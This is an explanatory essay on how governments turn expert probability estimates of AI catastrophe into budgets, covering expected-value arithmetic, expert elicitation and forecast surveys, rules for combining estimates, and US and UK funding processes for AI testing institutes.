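# How policymakers turn low-probability estimates of AI catastrophe into budgets

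## The steps between a probability and a budget

On 25 June 2026 the US House science committee had to write a yearly sum into a bill for the government's AI testing centre. The bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, told the committee that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

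Governments routinely set money aside for disasters that will probably not happen, such as an asteroid strike or a pandemic far worse than Covid-19. More recently, they have also been asked to fund protection against a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence. Experts put its probability anywhere from far below 1% to above 10%, and even if they all agreed, their estimate would not determine a budget. Somebody has to decide how far to trust it, what the harm would cost, what rule to use to turn those judgments into advice, and how the danger compares with others that need money. Ministers or legislators then have to agree on a sum.

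| Step | What comes out of it | Who usually acts |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | A probability of catastrophe over a stated period | Forecasters and subject experts |
| Weight given to the evidence | A judgment of how far to rely on that probability | Agency analysts |
| Valuation | A value, often in money, for the harm | Agency analysts and government economists |
| Decision rule | A recommendation on whether to act, and how strongly | Agency analysts, under guidance from finance ministries |
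| Ranking against other risks | A place beside floods, wars and pandemics | National risk units |
| Appropriation | Legal permission to spend a particular sum | Legislators, after finance ministries have bargained with departments |

Real decisions seldom pass through all six steps in order. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, a legal paper on how US agencies handle extreme risks, found no public regulatory assessment that put a value on mitigating pandemics or on regulating misaligned AI. This is partly because Circular A-4, the White House budget office's manual for economic analysis, applies to official rulemakings. An agency that wants to restrict a product must analyse the costs and effects of the restriction, but the circular does not require a congressional committee to do such an analysis when it chooses a budget for a testing centre.

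Agencies can also overlook a risk before any analyst sees an estimate of it. According to Phillips-Robins, Congress, the public and the White House have the most influence over what agencies attend to. About a third of agency regulations follow from explicit congressional requirements, and most of the others are routine updates of older rules. A risk that no law requires agencies to address and no existing rule covers starts at a disadvantage, even if its estimated probability is high.

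### What the probability refers to

A tail risk is a very harmful outcome at the unlikely end of the range of possibilities. Phillips-Robins, for example, cites an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimate of a 90% chance that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would cause two to five degrees of warming. That leaves roughly a 5% chance of greater warming, which a planner who prepares only for the middle of the range would miss. Whether an AI catastrophe is a tail risk depends on whose estimate one accepts, because the term fits a probability of 0.1% well but hardly fits one of 10%.

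The probability of a catastrophe depends on the death toll used to define one. A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, but published cut-offs range from tens of millions of deaths to billions. Phillips-Robins uses tens of millions, which barely includes Covid-19, with an estimated 22 million deaths at the time of writing. A cut-off of one billion would exclude it. Two forecasters who agree about the world could therefore give probabilities of 5% and 0.5% for "a catastrophe" because they define the word differently.

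An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, for instance under an irreversible worldwide tyranny. Phillips-Robins considers catastrophic and existential risks together because many of the same policies guard against both and "often, only the numbers are different". But the numbers matter a great deal for a budget. An analyst who counts only people now alive will find the death of everyone somewhat worse than the death of nine people in ten. If the analyst also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent, it becomes far worse, and preventing it justifies correspondingly more spending.

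A probability also needs a time period. If the risk is constant, a 1% chance over a century is about 0.01% a year, so a legislature that budgets annually has good reason to ask which figure it is looking at. For AI, the assumption of constant risk is doubtful because the systems change so much from year to year.

### Expected value, and what money can change

The usual way to combine a probability with a harm is to calculate the expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a hazard has a 1% chance of killing 10 million people over the next decade and a 99% chance of killing nobody. The expected toll is 0.01 × 10,000,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 100,000 deaths. The actual toll will be either 10 million or zero, but an official can use the expected toll to compare this hazard with one that reliably kills 10,000 people every year, which has the same expected toll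 over the decade.

Suppose a programme would lower the chance from 1.0% to 0.9%. Its supporters can truthfully call this a 10% relative cut in the risk, and its critics an absolute cut of 0.1 percentage points (pp). The relative figure is useful only alongside the starting risk, because a 10% cut in a one-in-a-million risk is a change of 0.00001pp. To find what the programme achieves, an analyst multiplies the absolute change by the number of deaths the catastrophe would cause: 0.001 × 10,000,000, or 10,000 fewer expected deaths.

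So the hazard costs 100,000 expected deaths and the programme prevents 10,000 of them. Only the smaller number belongs on the benefit side of a budget request. In symbols, let p₀ be the probability of the catastrophe without the programme, p₁ the probability with it, and L the loss if the catastrophe happens. Then:

Size of the risk = p₀ × L

Benefit of the programme = (p₀ − p₁) × L

Dangers can rank in opposite orders by expected deaths and by how many of those deaths a programme would prevent. Take a second hazard that would also kill 10 million people but has only a 0.2% chance of happening. Its expected toll is 20,000, a fifth of the first hazard's. If a programme of the same cost could cut that chance to 0.05%, it would prevent 15,000 expected deaths, 50% more than the programme against the first hazard. Phillips-Robins lists a supernova close to the solar system among the remote natural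 risks. No government can change its probability, so spending money to prevent it would achieve nothing.

People easily confuse the two quantities, which does harm in debates about AI. A survey of experts on the probability of catastrophe yields, at best, p₀ and no information about p₁. One respondent might answer 10% and believe that no public programme would help much, while another answers 0.5% and believes that cheap, well-targeted testing would remove most of the danger. The second respondent has the better case for spending on testing, unless the first can identify another measure that works.

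Even p₀ is hard to get from a forecast, because people who forecast what will happen normally take into account what they expect governments to do about it. If a forecaster says 1% because she expects strict regulation, her figure without it might be several times higher, so her forecast is not a reason to skip the regulation. The return on spending is also rarely constant. In a field with almost no researchers, the first few million may pay for people who find the obvious problems. The next few million may lead to far fewer discoveries, or may pay for the equipment those people needed. Anyone requesting a budget has to address the effect of the additional money, which is a narrower and harder question than the total danger.

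Phillips-Robins describes a policymaker who can fund either an air pollution programme or research to keep especially effective bioweapons from terrorists. The programme is highly likely to save a few thousand lives, while the research has a very small chance of averting human extinction. The chance that the research would prevent an extinction that would otherwise happen is uncertain. It must be smaller than the chance of extinction by bioweapon, possibly by orders of magnitude, and there is even less evidence for estimating it.

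### Known odds and deep uncertainty

This arithmetic requires probabilities, which car insurers can estimate from millions of past accidents, but no such record exists for a catastrophe that has never happened. Some decision theorists therefore distinguish risk, where the odds are known or calculable, from deep uncertainty, where analysts cannot agree on or defend any numerical probability. The economist Frank Knight drew an early version of this distinction. John Maynard Keynes gave its best-known examples in 1937, including the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. He wrote that in such matters there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". The economists John Kay and Mervyn King extend the point to pandemics, nuclear annihilation and "our subjection to robots", and argue that people can only tell stories about them.

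Milton Friedman thought the distinction invalid. People may refuse to give a probability for an attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but they still take the train to work, and they would stay at home if they thought the chance was more than negligible. Their behaviour therefore fits a low probability. A related argument, the Dutch book, is meant to show that it is irrational to ignore the laws of probability. Suppose someone pays 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains tomorrow, and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it does not. She has spent £1.20 and will collect £1 whatever the weather, so she is certain to lose 20p. To avoid such losses, she has to make sure that the probabilities implied by her bets add up to one.

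A policymaker could decline to bet. Phillips-Robins answers that doing nothing is also a policy with consequences, just as a pedestrian at a crossing who doesn't walk has chosen to wait. On this view, deep uncertainty is an incoherent idea for practical government. The hardest counterexample to answer comes from the social theorist Jon Elster, who asks whether anyone would act on the probability a political scientist gave, if pressed, that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. Phillips-Robins responds that officials should deal with bad estimates by making better ones.

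That response is reasonable, but the argument from forced choice shows only that officials act as if certain numbers were true, not that they have the grounds for those numbers that Keynes said were missing. Nor does a budget reveal how likely a government thinks a catastrophe is. Suppose a government that weighs expected costs and benefits turns down a $100 million programme against a possible loss of $10 trillion. It is acting as though the programme had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the loss. That could be because it thinks the catastrophe is nearly impossible, or because it thinks the catastrophe is quite likely but the programme wouldn't work.

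### The two institutes

Much of the argument over public money for AI risk concerns an American and a British body that test advanced AI systems, both of which have changed their names.

The American body is CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as SSTI, a non-profit that follows innovation policy, reported at the time. The June 2026 bill would have renamed it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and that month's funding debate used the name CAISI. By October the administration had instead chosen the current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which appears in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*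 (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the British counterpart of the American centre. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes its work as testing new AI systems, researching their capabilities and risks, and developing technical standards. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a similar role for the American centre, with more emphasis on serving as industry's main point of contact in government.

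The difference between p₀ and p₁ is hard to estimate for both bodies, because a test result does not make a model safer until a company fixes the model or a government restricts it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the companies' cooperation with the American centre began as a voluntary agreement. The effect of a larger testing budget therefore depends heavily on what other people do with the findings. The money also buys information, including evidence that could raise or lower the estimate of the danger itself.

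### How the money is set

Congress funds programmes of this kind in two stages, described in Saturno's (2023) Congressional Research Service report, *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*. An authorization is a law that establishes or continues an agency or programme, and it may suggest a sum. An appropriation is a separate law that allows the agency to spend money from the Treasury. An authorization by itself provides no funds, so the June 2026 bill, which was an authorization, would not have paid for any staff even if it had become law.

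Since the 1920s, when the phrase "authorized to be appropriated" came into use, the amount named in an authorization has served as a recommendation to the appropriations committees. It also acts as a procedural ceiling, because the rules of both chambers generally limit appropriations to what an earlier law has authorized. Authorizing committees that find it impractical to name a figure can write "such sums as are necessary" and leave the amount to the appropriators.

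The ceiling is loosely enforced. House members can formally object to unauthorized money, but the House Rules Committee typically waives the objection once House and Senate negotiators have agreed on a final text, according to a Congressional Budget Office account reproduced in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process*. Congress can also fund a body that no law has established by name. CAISI, for example, had an appropriation for fiscal 2026 while the bill to establish it in law was still in committee.

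In Britain, most of the bargaining takes place inside the government, in a Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years. According to the government's explainer *What is a Spending Review?* (2024), ministers first choose priorities, and departments then send their requests to the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the finance ministry's second-ranking minister. The Chief Secretary's officials check whether the requests fit those priorities and offer value for money. The Chief Secretary then negotiates a settlement with each department's minister, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer approves the final budgets. To be funded, a proposal for spending on AI risk has to compete first with the other things its own department wants and then with what every other department wants.

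Members of Parliament approve spending each year through the Estimates, the government's formal requests for funds (Fox, 2025, *What role does Parliament play in the Spending Review?*). They do not vote on the Spending Review itself, which covers only about 40% of public spending because it excludes pensions, benefits and debt interest, which rise and fall with demand.

The United States makes new funding decisions every year, while the UK sets budgets for several years at a time. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) fixed day-to-day budgets until 2028-29 and investment budgets until 2029-30. The next Review is due in 2027, when some departments face real-terms cuts, according to PoliticsHome's *Treasury Minister Warns Some Departments Face Real-Terms Cuts At Spending Review* (2026). Fox notes that the limits are less firm in practice than in theory, because political pressure and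 emergencies lead ministers to reopen them. UK AISI benefited from this flexibility in October 2026, when the Chancellor announced extra money for it between Reviews, ahead of the Budget.

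## How expert probabilities are gathered and combined

Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so every published probability of one began as somebody's judgment. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining and combining such judgments. It prevents some mistakes and gives officials written reasons they can check, but it cannot replace the accident records that insurers have.

### How an elicitation works

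The organisers first define the event precisely enough that people will later agree on whether it happened. A death toll above a tenth of the world's population within five years is a much better definition than "AI goes badly wrong", which is too vague to use. Once the organisers add that AI must be the cause, people could again disagree, for instance about a war in which both sides used AI to choose targets.

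Organisers then choose the experts, and for AI the result can depend largely on whom they choose. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, but many have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Many safety specialists, who know those concepts well, joined the field because they were already convinced of the danger. Some organisers therefore add superforecasters, who have made unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments but often know little about AI.

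Training comes next, because most people are too sure of themselves. In a reliability assessment for the Australian Department of Defence, experts gave ranges that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value. The average expert's ranges contained it 36% of the time. Practice questions with known answers let participants see their own overconfidence before they give the estimates that will be used.

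Each participant then writes down an estimate alone, so that the most senior person in the room doesn't influence everyone else's. Discussion follows. In the Delphi method, participants see one another's ratings and reasons anonymously over several rounds and can revise their own in each. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used it partly to resolve disagreements that came only from misread definitions. Participants may drift towards the middle because it is comfortable, and the organisers may mistake this for consensus. The organisers combine the final estimates, usually weighting every participant equally.

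### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the "classical model", which gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. According to *Expert Elicitation*, experts answer both the target questions, whose answers nobody knows, and calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows.

For each calibration question, an expert typically gives a low, a middle and a high value: her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If she judges her own uncertainty well, the truth will fall below the low value 5% of the time, between the low and middle values 45% of the time, between the middle and high values 45% of the time, and above the high value 5% of the time. The analyst counts where the true values actually fell and computes the mismatch:

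I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the expected share of true values in each of the four intervals and sᵢ is the observed share. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. For N questions, it is approximately the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × I(s, p). Aspinall (2013), in *expert elicitation procedure*, presents the score as a test of the hypothesis that the expert is well calibrated.

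Suppose Ann and Ben each answer 20 questions. Ann's four intervals contain 2, 8, 8 and 2 of the true values, close to the ideal of 1, 9, 9 and 1, and her calibration score is 0.62. Ben's contain 5 each, so half the true values fall outside the ranges he thought had a 90% chance of containing them, and his score is about 0.00014.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The classical model therefore includes an information score, which rises as an expert's distributions become more concentrated than an even spread over the whole plausible range. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a threshold. If Ann's information score is 1.0 and Ben's is 2.5, her weight is 0.62 and his is 0.00035, which the threshold then reduces to zero. Ben's narrow ranges can't make up for his poor calibration, because information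 scores usually differ by a small factor and calibration scores by orders of magnitude. The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions for each target question. *Cooke's procedure for expert judgement* adds a robustness check that repeats the calculation with one expert removed at a time.

Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the method as fairly demanding, but it has a long record of use. Cooke and Goossens reviewed 45 expert panels, all under contract to organisations that examined and approved the results. In 26 of 33 further studies between 2006 and 2015, weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally on calibration questions that the analysts had held back from the scoring. In *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, Cooke (2022) lists applications including disease-burden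 studies for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the World Health Organization, as well as work on melting ice sheets.

Good calibration questions are hard to find for a distant catastrophe. An analyst can test a food-poisoning specialist on last year's infections, which closely resemble the quantity the specialist has to estimate. The analyst can test AI forecasters on benchmark scores or company revenues, but nobody knows whether skill at those questions carries over to predicting the end of civilisation. Waiting for the outcome wouldn't help much either. If one forecaster says 1% and another 5%, both expect no catastrophe, and it would take something like a hundred comparable cases to tell which was better calibrated.

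### What researchers and forecasters have answered

The best-known AI figures come from a survey of researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The survey has no discussion stage and no performance weights. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, which covered 2,778 researchers. Each person who reached the extinction section saw one of three questions. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second added "within the next 100 years". The third had no time limit and asked about the same outcome only if it resulted from human inability to control advanced AI.

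The median was 5% for the general question, 5% for the version with a time limit and 10% for the version about losing control. The last figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause the outcome. Different people answered each version, so each person may have been consistent, but a group whose median doubles when the question becomes narrower doesn't have a firm estimate.

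*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a much higher answer to a nearly identical version of the general question, which was put to the audience at a public event at Harvard. Their median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% band. People who attend an event on AI risk are an unusual sample, and they chose from bands, whereas the researchers had typed in a number. The organisers had also added a remark about AI developing "unimpeded", and AI had advanced considerably in the two years between the surveys.

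In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, tried to find out whether argument would bring such views together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put 80 superforecasters and 89 experts through four stages of forecasting and debate over several months, with rewards for accuracy and for reasons that improved other people's forecasts (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the design). The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause one by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.1% and 0.38%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*

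After months of paid argument, the two groups' estimates still differed by a factor of six to eight. The institute then brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and neither side moved much. When the organisers asked about a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the concerned group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%, so much of the disagreement seems to have been about what will happen this century.

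The institute's current exercise is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same kinds of people repeatedly over three years. An early round drew 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) divides the experts into computer scientists, industry professionals, economists and think-tank staff. In May and June 2026 the panel forecast the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe, again with a threshold of 10% of the world's population. The experts' medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, except for the row without a scenario, which comes from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

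| Assumed AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An official could truthfully tell a minister either that experts put the risk at 0.08% or that they put it at 10%. Both figures come from the same panel in the same month and refer to the same event, though one is 125 times the other.

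### How the definition moves the answer

Saeri and colleagues, a team from MIT and the University of Queensland, published much higher estimates in June 2026. They ran a three-round Delphi study in late 2025 with 272 experts, who rated 24 AI risks over the next five years. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, assuming organisations continued their existing practices. The highest figure, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, was 21.5%, about 70 times LEAP's 0.3% for almost the same period.

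Most of that gap probably comes from different definitions of "catastrophic". In the Delphi study, the word covered more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. LEAP's threshold was the death of 10% of the world's population, or more than 800 million people. LEAP also asked about a smaller event, one that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by 2050, and a 25% chance of happening by 2031 if it happened at all. Multiplying the two gives about 16%, which is well within the range of the Delphi results.

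Saeri and colleagues also reported means, which a few high answers can pull up, while LEAP reported medians. Saeri and colleagues caution that their percentages summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies, and that experts may have pictured different harms at the same level of the scale. Adding the 24 percentages together would be a mistake because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a bioweapon fits under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

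The Delphi study has an advantage for budgeting, though, because its experts rated every risk a second time, assuming that governments and companies took pragmatic measures against it. Under that assumption, the number of risks rated above 10% fell from 18 to five. The second ratings are an attempt to estimate p₁, the probability with a programme in place. Nobody estimated the cost of the measures, so officials can't yet turn the difference between the ratings into a budget line.

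Such details are easily lost before estimates reach ministers. In one survey, experts gave catastrophic harm an average probability of 21.5%. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reported this in its headline as the share of scientists, one in five, who thought AI could develop dangerous capabilities. Forecasting organisations make mistakes too. One LEAP question asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later judge that a given scenario had come true, but the Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as probabilities of the scenario itself. It corrected the report after readers objected in the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

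### Turning many numbers into one

Suppose four experts agree on the definition of an AI catastrophe and the period to consider, and estimate its probability at 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%. There are at least three respectable ways to combine their estimates.

- The arithmetic mean is (0.1 + 1 + 5 + 20) / 4 = 6.5%.
- The median is halfway between the two middle answers, 1% and 5%, so it is 3%.
- For the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), which gives 0.0010, 0.0101, 0.0526 and 0.25. The fourth root of their product is 0.0191, and converting back gives 0.0191 / 1.0191 = 1.9%.

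The arithmetic mean is right if one of the four experts has the correct model of the world and the official has no idea which. Each expert then has a one-in-four chance of being the one with the correct model, and the laws of probability require averaging their answers. The mean is also the natural choice for calculating expected deaths, but the highest answer dominates it. If the expert who said 20% had said 60%, the mean would rise to 16.5%, while the median would stay at 3%.

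That stability is the reason to use the median. A large survey always includes some people who misread the question or type a number carelessly, and their answers barely change the median. But the answers of a well-informed minority barely change it either. In the AI Impacts survey, the median answer to the general question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. An official who sees only the median will not know that many researchers gave far higher figures.

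Averaging odds makes sense when each expert holds a different piece of the evidence and they tend to be wrong by multiples, so that 0.1% and 10% are about equally far from 1%. It also handles news consistently, because a discovery that triples every expert's odds triples the combined odds. But very low answers strongly affect the result. If the most sceptical expert said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the combined figure would fall from 1.9% to 0.6%, and a single answer of exactly zero would make it zero. This is a problem for AI forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, seven people gave a zero probability of extinction from AI, and the rest ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

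For a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people, the arithmetic mean gives about 650,000 expected deaths, while the averaged odds give about 190,000. A funding request should therefore state which rule produced its estimate. For AI risk, the arithmetic mean seems the easiest to defend in an expected-value calculation because experts differ more in their theories than in their evidence, provided someone has checked the high answers for carelessness. Jones (2025) avoids the choice in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* He cites the researchers' medians but starts his spending model from 1%.

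No rule for combining estimates preserves the disagreement between experts. Four experts who all say 3% have the same median as the four in the example, but there is little point in paying to find out which of them is right. When estimates range from 0.1% to 20%, research that showed which expert to believe could change the whole budget. The median also hides how unsure each expert is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts and uncertainty within each expert's own forecasts contributed about equally to the total variation.

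### The track record

Some of these forecasters' shorter-term predictions have now come due. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd, himself a LEAP panellist, scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

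Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, the most famous open questions in mathematics, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. Forecasters did better on the economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on output or employment so far.

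The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a follow-up to the persuasion tournament, supports the same conclusion. By then, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups of forecasters had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, and their accuracy over all 38 questions was almost identical. Neither group's individual members beat a simple rule that nothing would change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is decent evidence for aggregation,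 at least on questions of this kind.

The experts' slightly better forecasts of AI progress don't show that their estimates of catastrophic risk are also more accurate. For every risk the institute examined, it found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The test was limited, because the accuracy scores mixed AI questions with others on hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, and thirty-eight questions may be too few to reveal a modest link.

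The LEAP medians allow a rough check on how much an error about progress could matter. Leaving out intermediate scenarios, the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is:

P(catastrophe) = P(rapid) × 10% + P(slow) × 2%

A forecaster who puts the chance of rapid progress at 20% gets a 3.6% chance of catastrophe. If she learns from her mistakes and raises the chance of rapid progress to 80%, she gets 8.4%, more than double. That is a good reason to distrust low estimates that rest mainly on slow progress. But even certainty about rapid progress would raise her estimate only to 10%, and the estimates of the concerned and sceptical groups in the 22-person exercise differed by a factor of more than 150. Most of that gap must come from different expectations about what happens once AI is very capable. For example, some LEAP forecasters thought that smaller disasters would frighten governments into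 action before anything killed a tenth of humanity, a belief that none of the resolved questions tests.

AI models are now used as forecasters too. One matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's standard benchmark in July 2026, and that September the institute began publishing the median forecast of four leading models. The median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe, using LEAP's 10% threshold, was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 figure is three times the human experts' 2%, although individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models may well have had access to the human surveys, so their forecasts can't be treated as independent evidence. Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers now need to learn how the models' performance declines on less conventional questions. There are few test questions about catastrophes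 for either models or human forecasters.

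## How agencies mark down speculative evidence

An official who receives a forecast of a 10% chance of catastrophe can discount it by treating the risk as zero, refusing to act until somebody proves the danger, moving the estimate towards what she already believed, or paying for better evidence. All four responses can seem cautious, but they lead to very different budgets.

### Treating a small risk as zero

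Lawyers call a risk de minimis when it is too small to bother with. Phillips-Robins notes that some agencies ignore risks below an arbitrary probability, and that the US Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies round small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero. In one such case, *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc*, Justice O'Connor (1983) wrote for a unanimous Court that upheld a regulator's assumption that buried nuclear waste would never leak.

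Federal agencies have to consider the environmental effects of their major actions, including licensing nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave its licensing boards a standard table of figures so that they wouldn't reargue the dangers of waste storage for every plant. The table listed leaks from a sealed underground repository as zero. The Commission admitted that water might get in, dissolve the waste and carry it out, and it called the evidence that a suitable site existed "tentative but favorable". An appeals court ruled in 1982 that the Commission could not exclude this uncertainty from its licensing decisions, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling.

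O'Connor stressed that the zero was only one figure for use in licensing, while separate government programmes worked on where and how to store the waste. The rest of the table was pessimistic enough to compensate, since it assumed that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the repository was sealed. She added that courts should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Elliott (2021) objects in a legal paper on that doctrine that no court has ever explained how it differs from ordinary deference.

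The decision therefore gives little support to an agency that ignores a risk. The Commission had modelled a leak and published its doubts, and although it entered a zero in the licensing table, the government still budgeted for other programmes to deal with the storage problem.

The benefit of a programme is (p₀ − p₁) × L, where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of catastrophe without and with the programme, and L is the loss. If an official sets p₀ to zero in a budget request, the benefit is zero however large L might be. With a cut-off, whether an agency counts a risk also depends on how analysts divide it up. Suppose an agency ignores anything below 1 in 10,000, and analysts identify 20 separate routes to an AI catastrophe, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance. The agency would ignore all of them, although together they come to about 1 in 1,000.

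### Asking for proof first

A demand for proof can block action even on a risk that experts consider large, if the evidence behind their estimate falls short. In 1980, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene, which causes cancer, because the safety agency had not first shown that existing exposures posed a significant risk.

Governments have taken a similar position on AI. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most powerful models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes his view that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a written parliamentary answer (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) that the government would legislate where needed, but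 "on the basis of evidence where any serious gaps exist".

Neither statement specifies how much evidence would be enough, so a research body asking for money can't know which finding would count.

### Shrinking the estimate

Bayesian shrinkage moves the expert's figure towards a prior, the estimate the official would have made without the expert. The less reliable the expert's figure, the further it moves. The US Census Bureau does this with county poverty rates. Where its survey reached few households, the published rate depends more on a statistical model. Phillips-Robins recommends the same reasoning for extreme risks, though he gives no case of an agency applying it to one. He contrasts a local environmental clean-up, whose health benefits are modest but well known, with speculative medical research that might have enormous benefits. In his example, the official should trust the estimate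 for the research less and move it further towards what such projects usually achieve.

Small probabilities are easiest to handle on a log10 scale, where each step of 1 is a factor of ten. Let m₀ be the log of the prior and s₀ its standard deviation, and let x and s be the same quantities for the expert's estimate. If both uncertainties follow a normal curve on this scale, the combined estimate has a centre m and a variance v:

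m = (m₀/s₀² + x/s²) / (1/s₀² + 1/s²)

v = 1 / (1/s₀² + 1/s²)

Suppose the official's prior is 1 in 10,000, so m₀ = −4, with a standard deviation of 1. She thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the truth lies within a factor of ten of her figure. The expert says 10%, so x = −1, and she gives that estimate a standard deviation of 1.5, or a factor of about 30. Then:

m = (−4/1 − 1/2.25) / (1/1 + 1/2.25) = −4.444 / 1.444 = −3.08

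Converting back gives a median of about 0.08%, or 1 in 1,200. The expert's estimate has raised the official's median more than eightfold, but the new median is still about 120 times lower than that estimate.

Expected-value calculations use the mean, however, and the mean is much higher. With v = 0.69:

mean = 10^m × e^(v × (ln 10)² / 2) ≈ 0.00084 × 6.3 ≈ 0.5%

The mean is higher than the central figure because the curve is symmetrical only on a log scale. If the central figure is 0.1%, the true risk is as likely to be ten times higher as ten times lower, but the higher value adds 0.9 percentage points while the lower one subtracts only 0.09. In the official's combined estimate, there is about a one in ten chance that the risk exceeds 1%, and values above that level account for more than 70% of the mean.

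For a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people, the median implies about 8,400 expected deaths and the mean about 50,000. An official who uses the median in a cost-benefit calculation will therefore understate by a factor of six the value of any programme that cuts the risk by a fixed proportion. The mean suits this calculation, despite Bates's warning in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when estimates span several orders of magnitude. Most of the plausible values here do lie well below the mean, but money spent on protection does most of its good in the cases where the danger turns out to be high, just as fire insurance is worth buying because of the few houses that burn down.

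Distrusting the expert more also lowers the mean less than one might expect. If the official doubles the standard deviation on the expert's estimate to 3, the median falls to 1 in 5,000, but the mean is still about 0.2%. Even if she ignores the expert and uses only her prior of 1 in 10,000, give or take a factor of ten, the mean is 0.14%.

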